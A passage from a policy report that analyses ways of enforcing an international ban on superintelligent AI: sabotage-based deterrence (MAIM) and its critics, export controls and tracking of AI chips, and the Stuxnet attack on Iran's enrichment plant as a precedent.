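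Two governments with the same aircraft and the same fear of retaliation could therefore make opposite decisions. The credibility of a threat depends on what others think the coalition believes. MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody was yet threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. One plausible answer is that governments put the danger far below 8%. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr observes that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest with no sudden defeat approaching.

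A credible threat can also fail to deter. The coalition that puts the danger at 10% and has a 60% chance of success will attack, and the non-signatory may know that it will. But 60% is below the 83% needed to deter, so the non-signatory builds the datacenter anyway and the coalition bombs it, even though neither side has miscalculated. To deter this state, the coalition would have to raise the loss from 20 to more than 67, perhaps by threatening its ports or its army. That would probably provoke harsher retaliation, and if the expected harm from retaliation rose from 50 to above 60, the coalition would no longer want to attack.

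### The missing red line

A red line is the point at which the threatening state will act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI. They argue that rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs that was designing the next generation on its own.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also thinks a government could approach the line gradually. Suppose AI does 40% of a laboratory's research this spring, 50% in the summer and 60% in the autumn. No single increase looks worth a war, and the rival ends up objecting to 95% after tolerating 90%. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate AI research, doesn't help much, because a model good at ordinary programming will generally be good at programming AI as well.

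David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could produce ASI in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave time to disrupt it. The step-by-step approach depends heavily on how long a recursion takes. If spies need a month to notice, leaders need a month to decide, and each of three steps gets a month to work, the process takes five months. That is short enough to stop a year-long recursion but too long to stop one that takes three weeks. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so the projections on both sides are guesses.

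They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards, such as "reasonable". Delaney says that nobody has spelled out what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew no NATO country would ever do so.

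These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they are easier cases. A government that is unsure how much damage to the American grid would start a war can leave the grid alone. An AI company can't leave AI research alone without giving up its business, so it wants to know how far it can go. A bold government will keep going under a vague threat that would make a cautious one stop early. Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks to clear up most misunderstandings, and they say early sabotage could show a rival that it had crossed a line. That signal might work if the rival could tell sabotage from an ordinary hardware fault.

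MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in datacenters, roughly as the MIRI agreement does. This makes violations easier to see and gives the coalition more time, but it sacrifices some of the benefits of advanced AI. It also makes each attack harder to justify, because the first violations would probably be harmless. The coalition would have to argue that a government willing to break this limit will go on to break higher ones, and that stopping it will be harder later.

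### Judging how close a project is

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argues that watching a rival's progress towards ASI is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. (Hendrycks edits the magazine.)

Part of the difficulty, as MIRI notes, is that AI companies themselves have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Further training, or software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can also make a finished model considerably more capable, so an accurate test result stolen in March could be badly out of date by June. Foreign governments must judge all this from a distance, partly from what researchers say to each other, and the researchers may be boasting or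 mistaken.

Such errors would matter even if the spies were good. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the projects they investigate is close to ASI, and that they correctly judge 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that attacked on every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, and its rivals would learn that holding back doesn't protect them.

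Mazarr quotes the RAND commentary's warning that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that a misperception could easily upset the balance between them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to ASI, which they expect to happen with or without MAIM. They think MAIM helps because it gives states a reason to accept inspections and other ways of verifying each other's work.

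This is a reasonable case for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that the threat will work. MIRI finds the argument for inspections circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross the line, but without inspections it can't tell which projects have crossed it. It could instead threaten other targets, such as plainly harmless AI projects or sites unconnected with AI, but MIRI considers that unprecedented and says states would have reason to resist such blackmail. Governments may also agree to inspections without being threatened, for example because they want the same access to their rival.

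A coalition that enforces a limit on chips avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't have to judge the model, but it would still struggle to find a small hidden site.

### Hundreds of targets

The RAND critics also doubt that the attacker could hit enough targets. Mazarr restates their view that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI has a similar worry about malware. AI chips sit in many places, differ in design and belong to different companies, so an attack that worked on one cluster might not work on the next. Operators who noticed the attack could switch off the power to the remaining chips. By MIRI's figure, even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have.

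Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI work is very vulnerable. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all these threats would take so much time and effort that the owner might fall behind in the race. Delaney likewise lists the concentration of computing power as a reason to think sabotage could work.

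Both sides have a point, because they are partly discussing different goals. An attacker may need to hit only one site to interrupt a training run, but to prevent the next run as well, it has to destroy most of the chips that could do it. If a country has ten sites of 100,000 chips each and raids destroy eight of them, it still has 200,000 chips. A run that would have taken a month on all ten sites would then take five months. That is a serious delay, but the remaining chips would still pass the MIRI agreement's limit in under four hours.

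The objection therefore applies strongly to the United States and China, but much less to a small non-signatory with one or two datacenters. Such a state would probably also have more trouble replacing its chips, especially if the coalition controlled the factories that make them.

### Striking in time

Some critics doubt that governments would act soon enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that the case for MAIM holds only if China expects an American ASI to mean world domination and would rather risk war than accept that outcome. The United States must also prefer giving up some AI development to fighting China. Delaney, another critic of MAIM, thinks China might hold back for fear of escalation. China might also believe that it could catch up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would have little reason to attack. Although states hack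 each other constantly, a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project is far outside normal behaviour.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this underrates national security establishments. Spies and military hackers need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because that is already their job. They say many American analysts understand the stakes, and they assume that Chinese analysts do too. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that although the gap between American and Chinese AI is small, a country that automated its AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

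However, a government that prepares an attack may never order it. Armed forces plan for many wars that their leaders never start. Leaders also have a good reason to wait, since the evidence usually improves. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that a rival's project will cause a disaster, whose harm it counts as 1,000, and a strike would have a 60% chance of working. The strike would avert an expected harm of 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 30, less than the harm of 50 from retaliation, so the government waits. A year later it puts the danger at 20%, but the rival has dispersed its chips and the strike's chance of success has dropped to 20%. The strike would now avert 40, which is still less than 50, so the government again makes a sensible decision not to attack.

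The RAND critics describe a more extreme case, in which the leading state reaches ASI quickly and can then prevent the strike. That state would have a strong reason to hurry. A coalition could reduce its temptation to wait by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger an attack, as some of the MIRI agreement's thresholds begin to do. Some temptation would remain, because whoever orders the attack would still have to face the retaliation.

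### Sabotage that only delays

MIRI points out that developers monitor a model closely as it trains, so they may well notice interference and resume from a backup. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but MIRI's writer had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. The writer concedes that a few games are weak evidence about real wars, but the games show that experienced players don't automatically give up after an attack.

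Rehman and colleagues raise a deeper problem with deterrence. A state loses its ASI project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and gets caught, so it might as well try. In terms of the first condition, C is close to zero, so even a 99% chance of being stopped wouldn't deter the state. This argument is slightly overstated, because a defiant state that gets caught also loses the money it spent and perhaps some staff, but those losses may look small compared with the value of ASI.

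MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to deter by punishment rather than denial. Denial is usually more stable, but if sabotage can't reliably make the project fail, the attacker has to threaten things the government values more, which raises the risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would help even if sabotage could not stop a determined state for good. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, which would leave less for research. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their most severe threats for the most dangerous ones. If it fortified everything and refused to talk, other states would know how determined it was and could consider "sober next steps", which presumably include war. In practice, they doubt that any state would continue under this much pressure.

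The usefulness of a delay depends on what the attacker needs the time for. MAIM is meant to hold off ASI for some years while states build a verification system that can replace MAIM, but a ban might have to hold for decades. If each raid sets a project back by a year and leads to retaliation that inflicts a loss of 50 on the coalition, ten years of delay mean a loss of 500, unless the target gives up or runs out of ways to retaliate.

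### One estimate of the odds

Delaney has tried to put a number on the whole scheme. He breaks it into three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true, and takes the United States as the country in the lead:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70%).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
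- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. He is fairly sure that China will follow American progress, but less sure that its leaders will take speculation about world domination seriously. He also notes that even an ASI might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and any that survived would make a takeover very dangerous. He thinks most American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning total dominance, though hawks might see any concession as weakness.

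The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten points would bring the total to 39%, and lowering each by ten would bring it to 15%. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and he presents them that way.

Delaney also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it would be desirable. People who think researchers can't make ASI safe without a long pause may accept some airstrikes to get one, while those who think a pause would add little safety, or that nuclear war is the greater danger, will want to avoid the strikes. Advocates of a ban are mostly in the first group, but the coalition's members might not be.

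### RAND's game model

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

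Hypothetical payoffs show how this happens. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0), so both do it and each gets 1.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, lets the countries play repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each change makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in later rounds. A breakthrough that gave one side a lasting advantage would weaken that effect, since the other side might be unable to punish it afterwards.

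The outlook improves only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that doesn't do what its makers want. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation on stopping the spread of AGI. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage keeps the race going, and the added risk lowers each side's payoff by 2. A country that sabotages a cooperating rival now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get from cooperating. Sabotage is still the better response to sabotage, because it gives −1 rather than −2. Each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman assumed in their model.

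The two models differ mainly in how much they assume each government fears the shared danger. No one can learn from a formal model what Xi Jinping or an American president believes. Root's games also have only two players, both great powers. They give some indication of what might happen if the United States or China left a ban, but less of how a coalition would deal with a small holdout.

### Hardening instead of threatening

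Some of the RAND critics would rather make attacks on AI pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which they think would discourage conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and try not to fall far behind. The United States would also disperse, conceal and defend its datacenters, and prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks.

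This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on datacenters staying visible and vulnerable. Mazarr argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM includes first strikes by design. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two work differently, since MAIM's attacks come before the danger arrives and don't depend on retaliation, but they don't think this counts against MAIM.

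The disagreement is mainly about how suddenly ASI would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects the change to come unevenly and in many small steps, with some fields of science moving much more slowly than others. Discoveries would still need testing, and products would still need to be manufactured. If he is right, no country will suddenly gain the power to dominate the rest, and striking first makes little sense. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to quickly create a large lead, which would make waiting dangerous.

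Mazarr's plan is unlikely to satisfy people who want a ban because they fear extinction. Stronger power grids and better cyberdefences would help against terrorists or a badly behaved chatbot, but these people don't expect such measures to stop an ASI that is trying to kill everyone. Such an ASI could still emerge even if power shifts slowly between countries.

A non-signatory could adopt the same defences against a coalition. If dispersing and hiding its chips cut a strike's chance of success from 60% to 30%, the loss needed to deter the state would rise from 67 to 233, more than twice what it hoped to gain.

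## Export controls on AI chips: denying a state the means to build

Export controls limit how many chips a state can get, and therefore how many it can hide or disperse. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to hold back a country's AI development without sabotage or bombing. It is an imperfect precedent for enforcing a ban, because the United States aims to keep China behind, while a coalition would aim to prevent a non-signatory from doing any large training runs.

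### Why a few countries can block the supply

Nvidia or its American rival AMD usually designs the AI chip. TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers in Taiwan using lithography, which projects the pattern with light. The finest patterns need ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. ASML has never delivered one to China. Chinese factories use ASML's older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

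The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then joins the memory to the processor.

Suppliers can block production by withholding any one of these steps, so a government that wants to make its own AI chips has to replace them all. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can restrict TSMC's sales as well as Nvidia's. However, suppliers still sell plenty of equipment to China. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

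### Four years of changing rules

American controls have expanded "in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster put it in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The early rules covered chips above a certain performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China even the H20, one of these weaker chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock (Stewart and Eadicicco, *Nvidia will stop including China in its forecasts*, 2025). A few months later the government let H20 sales resume.

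In December 2025 Trump went further and said approved Chinese companies could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the US government taking 25%. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. The formal rule, which followed in January, capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

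Policy then swung back. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips abroad, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put three more measures into the annual defence bill. Eastland describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips a generation newer than the H200 for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, first by negotiating with allies and then by imposing American controls on their companies.
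- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

None of the three was yet law.

### How many chips got through

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (WFTV, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

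Beijing caused much of the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why.

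An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Perhaps most of the stored chips did not yet count as sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. Scher and colleagues' estimate ranges from 100,000 to one million H100s. American investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*.

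Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were barred from importing, provided the chips stayed in a datacenter in another country, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a datacenter will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives as about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

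That limit may hamper a company trying to match the best American models, but it is far too high for the MIRI agreement. 750 H100s at 40% use would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The rule also exempts product and video recommendation systems, which often run on the same kinds of chips.

### What the controls slowed

Chinese companies seem to want far more computing power than they have. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 at home in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The American licence applications cover 3.4 million chips, about three times what Huawei would ship at home in a year at that pace. Companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get, so the applications probably overstate the shortage, but the shortage is probably real.

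The shortage has not left Chinese models very far behind. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month gap after almost three years of controls. Without the controls, the gap might have closed entirely or been much the same, and there is no way to test which.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls the controls a failure. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain (Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*). Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, and Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. But losing access to Nvidia's better chips can make Tencent want worse domestic ones, which a subsidy can't do.

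A former congressman makes a similar argument in Townhall. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. The comparison has limits, because he is arguing against the three new bills and satellites are easier to make than AI chips.

By 2026 the Chinese government was turning away chips that the US had agreed to sell. It wanted to depend less on American technology, and it reportedly worried that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through US territory on the way to China (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*). A government that is willing to go without chips to become independent will be harder to threaten with export controls.

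Export controls on China have come too late to enforce a low limit on training. Suppose each of Huawei's 572,000 chips does a quarter of the work of an H100, a ratio invented for this example. Together they would equal 143,000 H100s, enough to exceed the MIRI agreement's limit in about five hours.

### If both great powers joined

An embargo would be much stronger if China helped to enforce it. Today a country that Nvidia refuses to supply can try to buy from Huawei. If both the United States and China joined the coalition, Huawei would have to refuse too, and the non-signatory would have no other large supplier. The coalition would still need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, but few governments would want to defy both Washington and Beijing to sell chips to a non-signatory.

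Most non-signatories could not make their own AI chips. China has spent heavily on its chip industry, has a huge home market and trains many engineers, yet it still buys chipmaking machines from ASML. A country without those advantages would probably need decades, and the coalition could watch it build the factory.

A small non-signatory needs very few chips, though. Suppose coalition members make five million AI chips a year and keep track of 99.9% of them. The remaining 5,000 would fill five hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. That success rate would be extremely high for customs work, yet a determined government would still have a good chance of buying some of the untracked chips.

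The outsider might also already have foreign chips on its soil. American cloud companies build datacenters in many countries, and a host government could seize one. The November rule covers some installed chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign datacenter needs a new American licence if it starts giving Chinese companies access above the limit, though a government that has seized a datacenter is unlikely to apply for one. The coalition could refuse to supply spare parts and future chips, but it could not stop the seized machines from running.

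### Tracking chips and switching them off

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could help find missing chips. The customer installs a program on its servers that collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations, a cryptographic check can also confirm that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that decline.

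Another way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after two milliseconds means that the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres away.

Several servers in different places can narrow down where the chip is. Slow connections make a chip look farther away than it is, but no reply can travel faster than light. However, a cheat can extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer from a permitted place.

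Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not to tell apart two datacenters in the same city. The method also can't show who is using the chip, so it would miss a forbidden customer renting it from abroad.

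The American semiconductor industry's trade association called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

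The bill may not produce strict checks. Its March 2026 text lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits, and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or a cheat can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. She says she has no legal training, but the problem she describes is familiar from nuclear inspections.

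A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet. The coalition would then know that the chip was missing, and perhaps where it was last seen, but the chip would keep working. To prevent that, the chip would need to shut itself down unless it regularly received new permission to run. Foster plans a bill along these lines, under which owners would need a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

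If licences lasted 30 days, someone who stole 1,000 newly licensed H100s could finish an illegal training run on day 29. Weekly licences would stop that run about a quarter of the way through, but 10,000 chips would still finish it in under three days. A licence that covered a fixed number of operations, rather than a fixed period, would close this gap.

Remote disabling has drawbacks. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could switch off, or threaten to switch off, every datacenter that used them, including those serving hospitals and banks. Governments would also have to trust whoever issued the licences, and Beijing's reported worries about the H200 suggest that some might not. A coalition that included both the United States and China could more easily insist on the mechanism, since buyers would have no other supplier. But chips already sold without it would keep running and would become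 more attractive to smugglers.

### The same task on fewer chips

Even a perfect embargo would weaken over time as programmers learned to do more with the same hardware. If a task takes N chips today and the computing it needs falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

N ÷ g^t chips.

The table starts from 1,000 chips. The middle column assumes the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues estimate, and the last column assumes a tenfold fall, which is within the range Barnett cites.

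| Years from now | Chips needed if computing falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 10 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | Less than 1 |

After four years at the slower rate, the task would fit on 12 chips, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI agreement lets anyone own without monitoring. A task that needs 100,000 chips today would fall below that limit in about eight years, which is short for a ban meant to last decades.

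These rates come from years when well-funded companies were working hard to improve their methods and often published the results. The MIRI agreement's ban on such research might slow progress considerably, even outside the coalition, where researchers would have fewer colleagues and less computing power for experiments. If the yearly factor fell to 1.5, it would take about ten years before the 1,000-chip task could be done with fewer than 16 chips. The embargo's useful life depends heavily on the size of this slowdown, which is a guess.

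The same progress helps a state that bought its chips before the embargo. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, and each year a tenth of the working ones break. After three years it has 729. If its methods improve threefold a year, those 729 can do what 729 × 27 = 19,683 chips could have done at the start. Even if the embargo stopped every new delivery, the state would have almost 20 times as much useful computing as it had when the embargo began.

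### When a cut-off works as a threat

Refusing to sell chips loses the coalition money but probably kills no one, so leaders should find it easier to order than an air raid. The loss is smallest when the supplier has other customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's datacenter revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief expected no effect on total revenue, because so many other buyers were waiting. A ban would probably reduce that demand by ending most large training runs in member states, which would give chipmakers more reason to lobby for exceptions or ignore smuggling.

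Governments also lose interest in enforcing controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Commerce Department later pointed to its record of approving and rejecting applications. A non-signatory that reads such reports may conclude it can wait out an embargo.

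The controls on China were also never much of a conditional threat. The United States did not offer to supply its best chips if China stopped training large models. It tightened and loosened the rules for its own reasons, so China could not secure its supply by behaving differently. The controls are therefore better evidence of how well withholding chips limits a state's AI development than of whether threatening to withhold them would persuade it to stop.

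Suppose a government would lose 100 if its chip supply stopped, and building its own industry would cost 30. If it sees a chance p of being cut off even when it obeys, building the industry is worthwhile as insurance when

100p > 30,

or when p is above 30%. A country that has watched the rules change several times in two years may well put p higher than that. A coalition could lower p by promising members a steady supply of monitored chips and then keeping the promise. For a small country the industry might cost 1,000, and then no value of p makes it worthwhile.

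A cut-off is therefore most promising against a small non-signatory that has few chips and can regain its supply by joining the ban. A large state has more reason to build its own chip factories, especially if it already plans to defy the ban, and once they work, a cut-off no longer threatens it. If a state already has a datacenter full of chips, the coalition would have to persuade its government to give them up or find a way to stop them from working.

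## Stuxnet: covert cyber sabotage of a protected facility

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to disable a guarded plant without bombing it. It was a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It attacked machines that Iran already owned, which an embargo could not have reached.

### The plant and the plan

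Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. At Natanz, Iran raised the concentration with centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. It linked them in groups of 164 called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so nobody could tell Iran's intentions from the equipment alone.

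Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts the American side, drawing mostly on books by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. Israel was pressing for an attack on Natanz. President George W. Bush's administration thought another American military campaign in the region politically impossible, but it feared that diplomacy alone wouldn't reassure Israel. Bush asked for a third option, and the military offered him a cyber operation, later code-named Olympic Games. American and Israeli agencies spent years planning and simulating it.

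Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators readings recorded during normal operation, so the plant's managers blamed human error. The control system was not connected to the internet. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) think employees may have carried the malware in without knowing it.

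*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz in the summer of 2010 and spread around the world. Security researchers found it and gradually worked out what it was for. Barack Obama, who had inherited the operation from Bush, decided to speed up the attacks anyway.

Iran played down the damage. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, claimed his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. A few days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him, admitting to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

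### Counting the broken machines

The best public figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, who reported every three months how many centrifuges the plant had and how many were enriching uranium.

Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security worked from these reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges in place in November 2009. By the following February it had disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 machines, in one section of the plant. They infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges around that time. A Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet* gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

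Even without sabotage, up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year, according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, about 217 of 8,692 machines would fail in three months. If Iran lost 1,000 in that time, that was four to five times the normal rate.

A bad batch of parts could also explain the failures, but Albright and colleagues thought it odd that machines with bad parts would run for so long before breaking. The malware contained settings that matched the normal running speed of Iran's centrifuges, but Albright's team could not confirm that Natanz used the control equipment it targeted. Ralph Langner, a security researcher who helped identify the target, writes in *To kill a centrifuge* that nobody knows how many controllers the worm infected and that the trouble could have had a completely different cause.

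Meanwhile, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated from IAEA data that Natanz was making about 90 kg a month by early 2011, 60% more than in 2009. BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran’s nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports* (2011) gives a similar rate. It reports 471 kg of the uranium compound for the 110 days to 5 February 2011, and about 68% of that weight is uranium, which works out to about 88 kg of uranium a month.

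Output could rise despite the breakages because much of the plant was idle. In February 2011 Iran had about 8,000 centrifuges installed, and at most 5,184 of them were enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that the staff may have replaced broken machines in the working cascades first.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Iran lost. If 5,184 machines make 90 kg a month, 1,000 of them make about 17 kg. If the attack kept 1,000 working machines out of use for six months, Iran lost about 104 kg, or five weeks of production at the 2011 rate. Many of the broken machines may not have been producing anything, in which case the loss was smaller. But the estimate leaves out the time Iran spent looking for the fault and any expansion it put off in the meantime.

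### How long was the delay?

Albright and colleagues, Lindsay and Barzashka all rely on the IAEA's reports, but they draw different conclusions from them.

Albright and colleagues say Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded "at least for a while" if they wanted to set Iran back without being noticed. They don't estimate the length of the delay, but they observe that output, although rising, stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) asked whether Stuxnet had caused an unexplained halt to enrichment that the IAEA reported in November 2010. If so, the effect was brief, because Jones found production steady over the six months to February. In a follow-up that Dawn reported, Albright's group still called Stuxnet's effect "significant", partly because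 the attack had rattled the Iranians.

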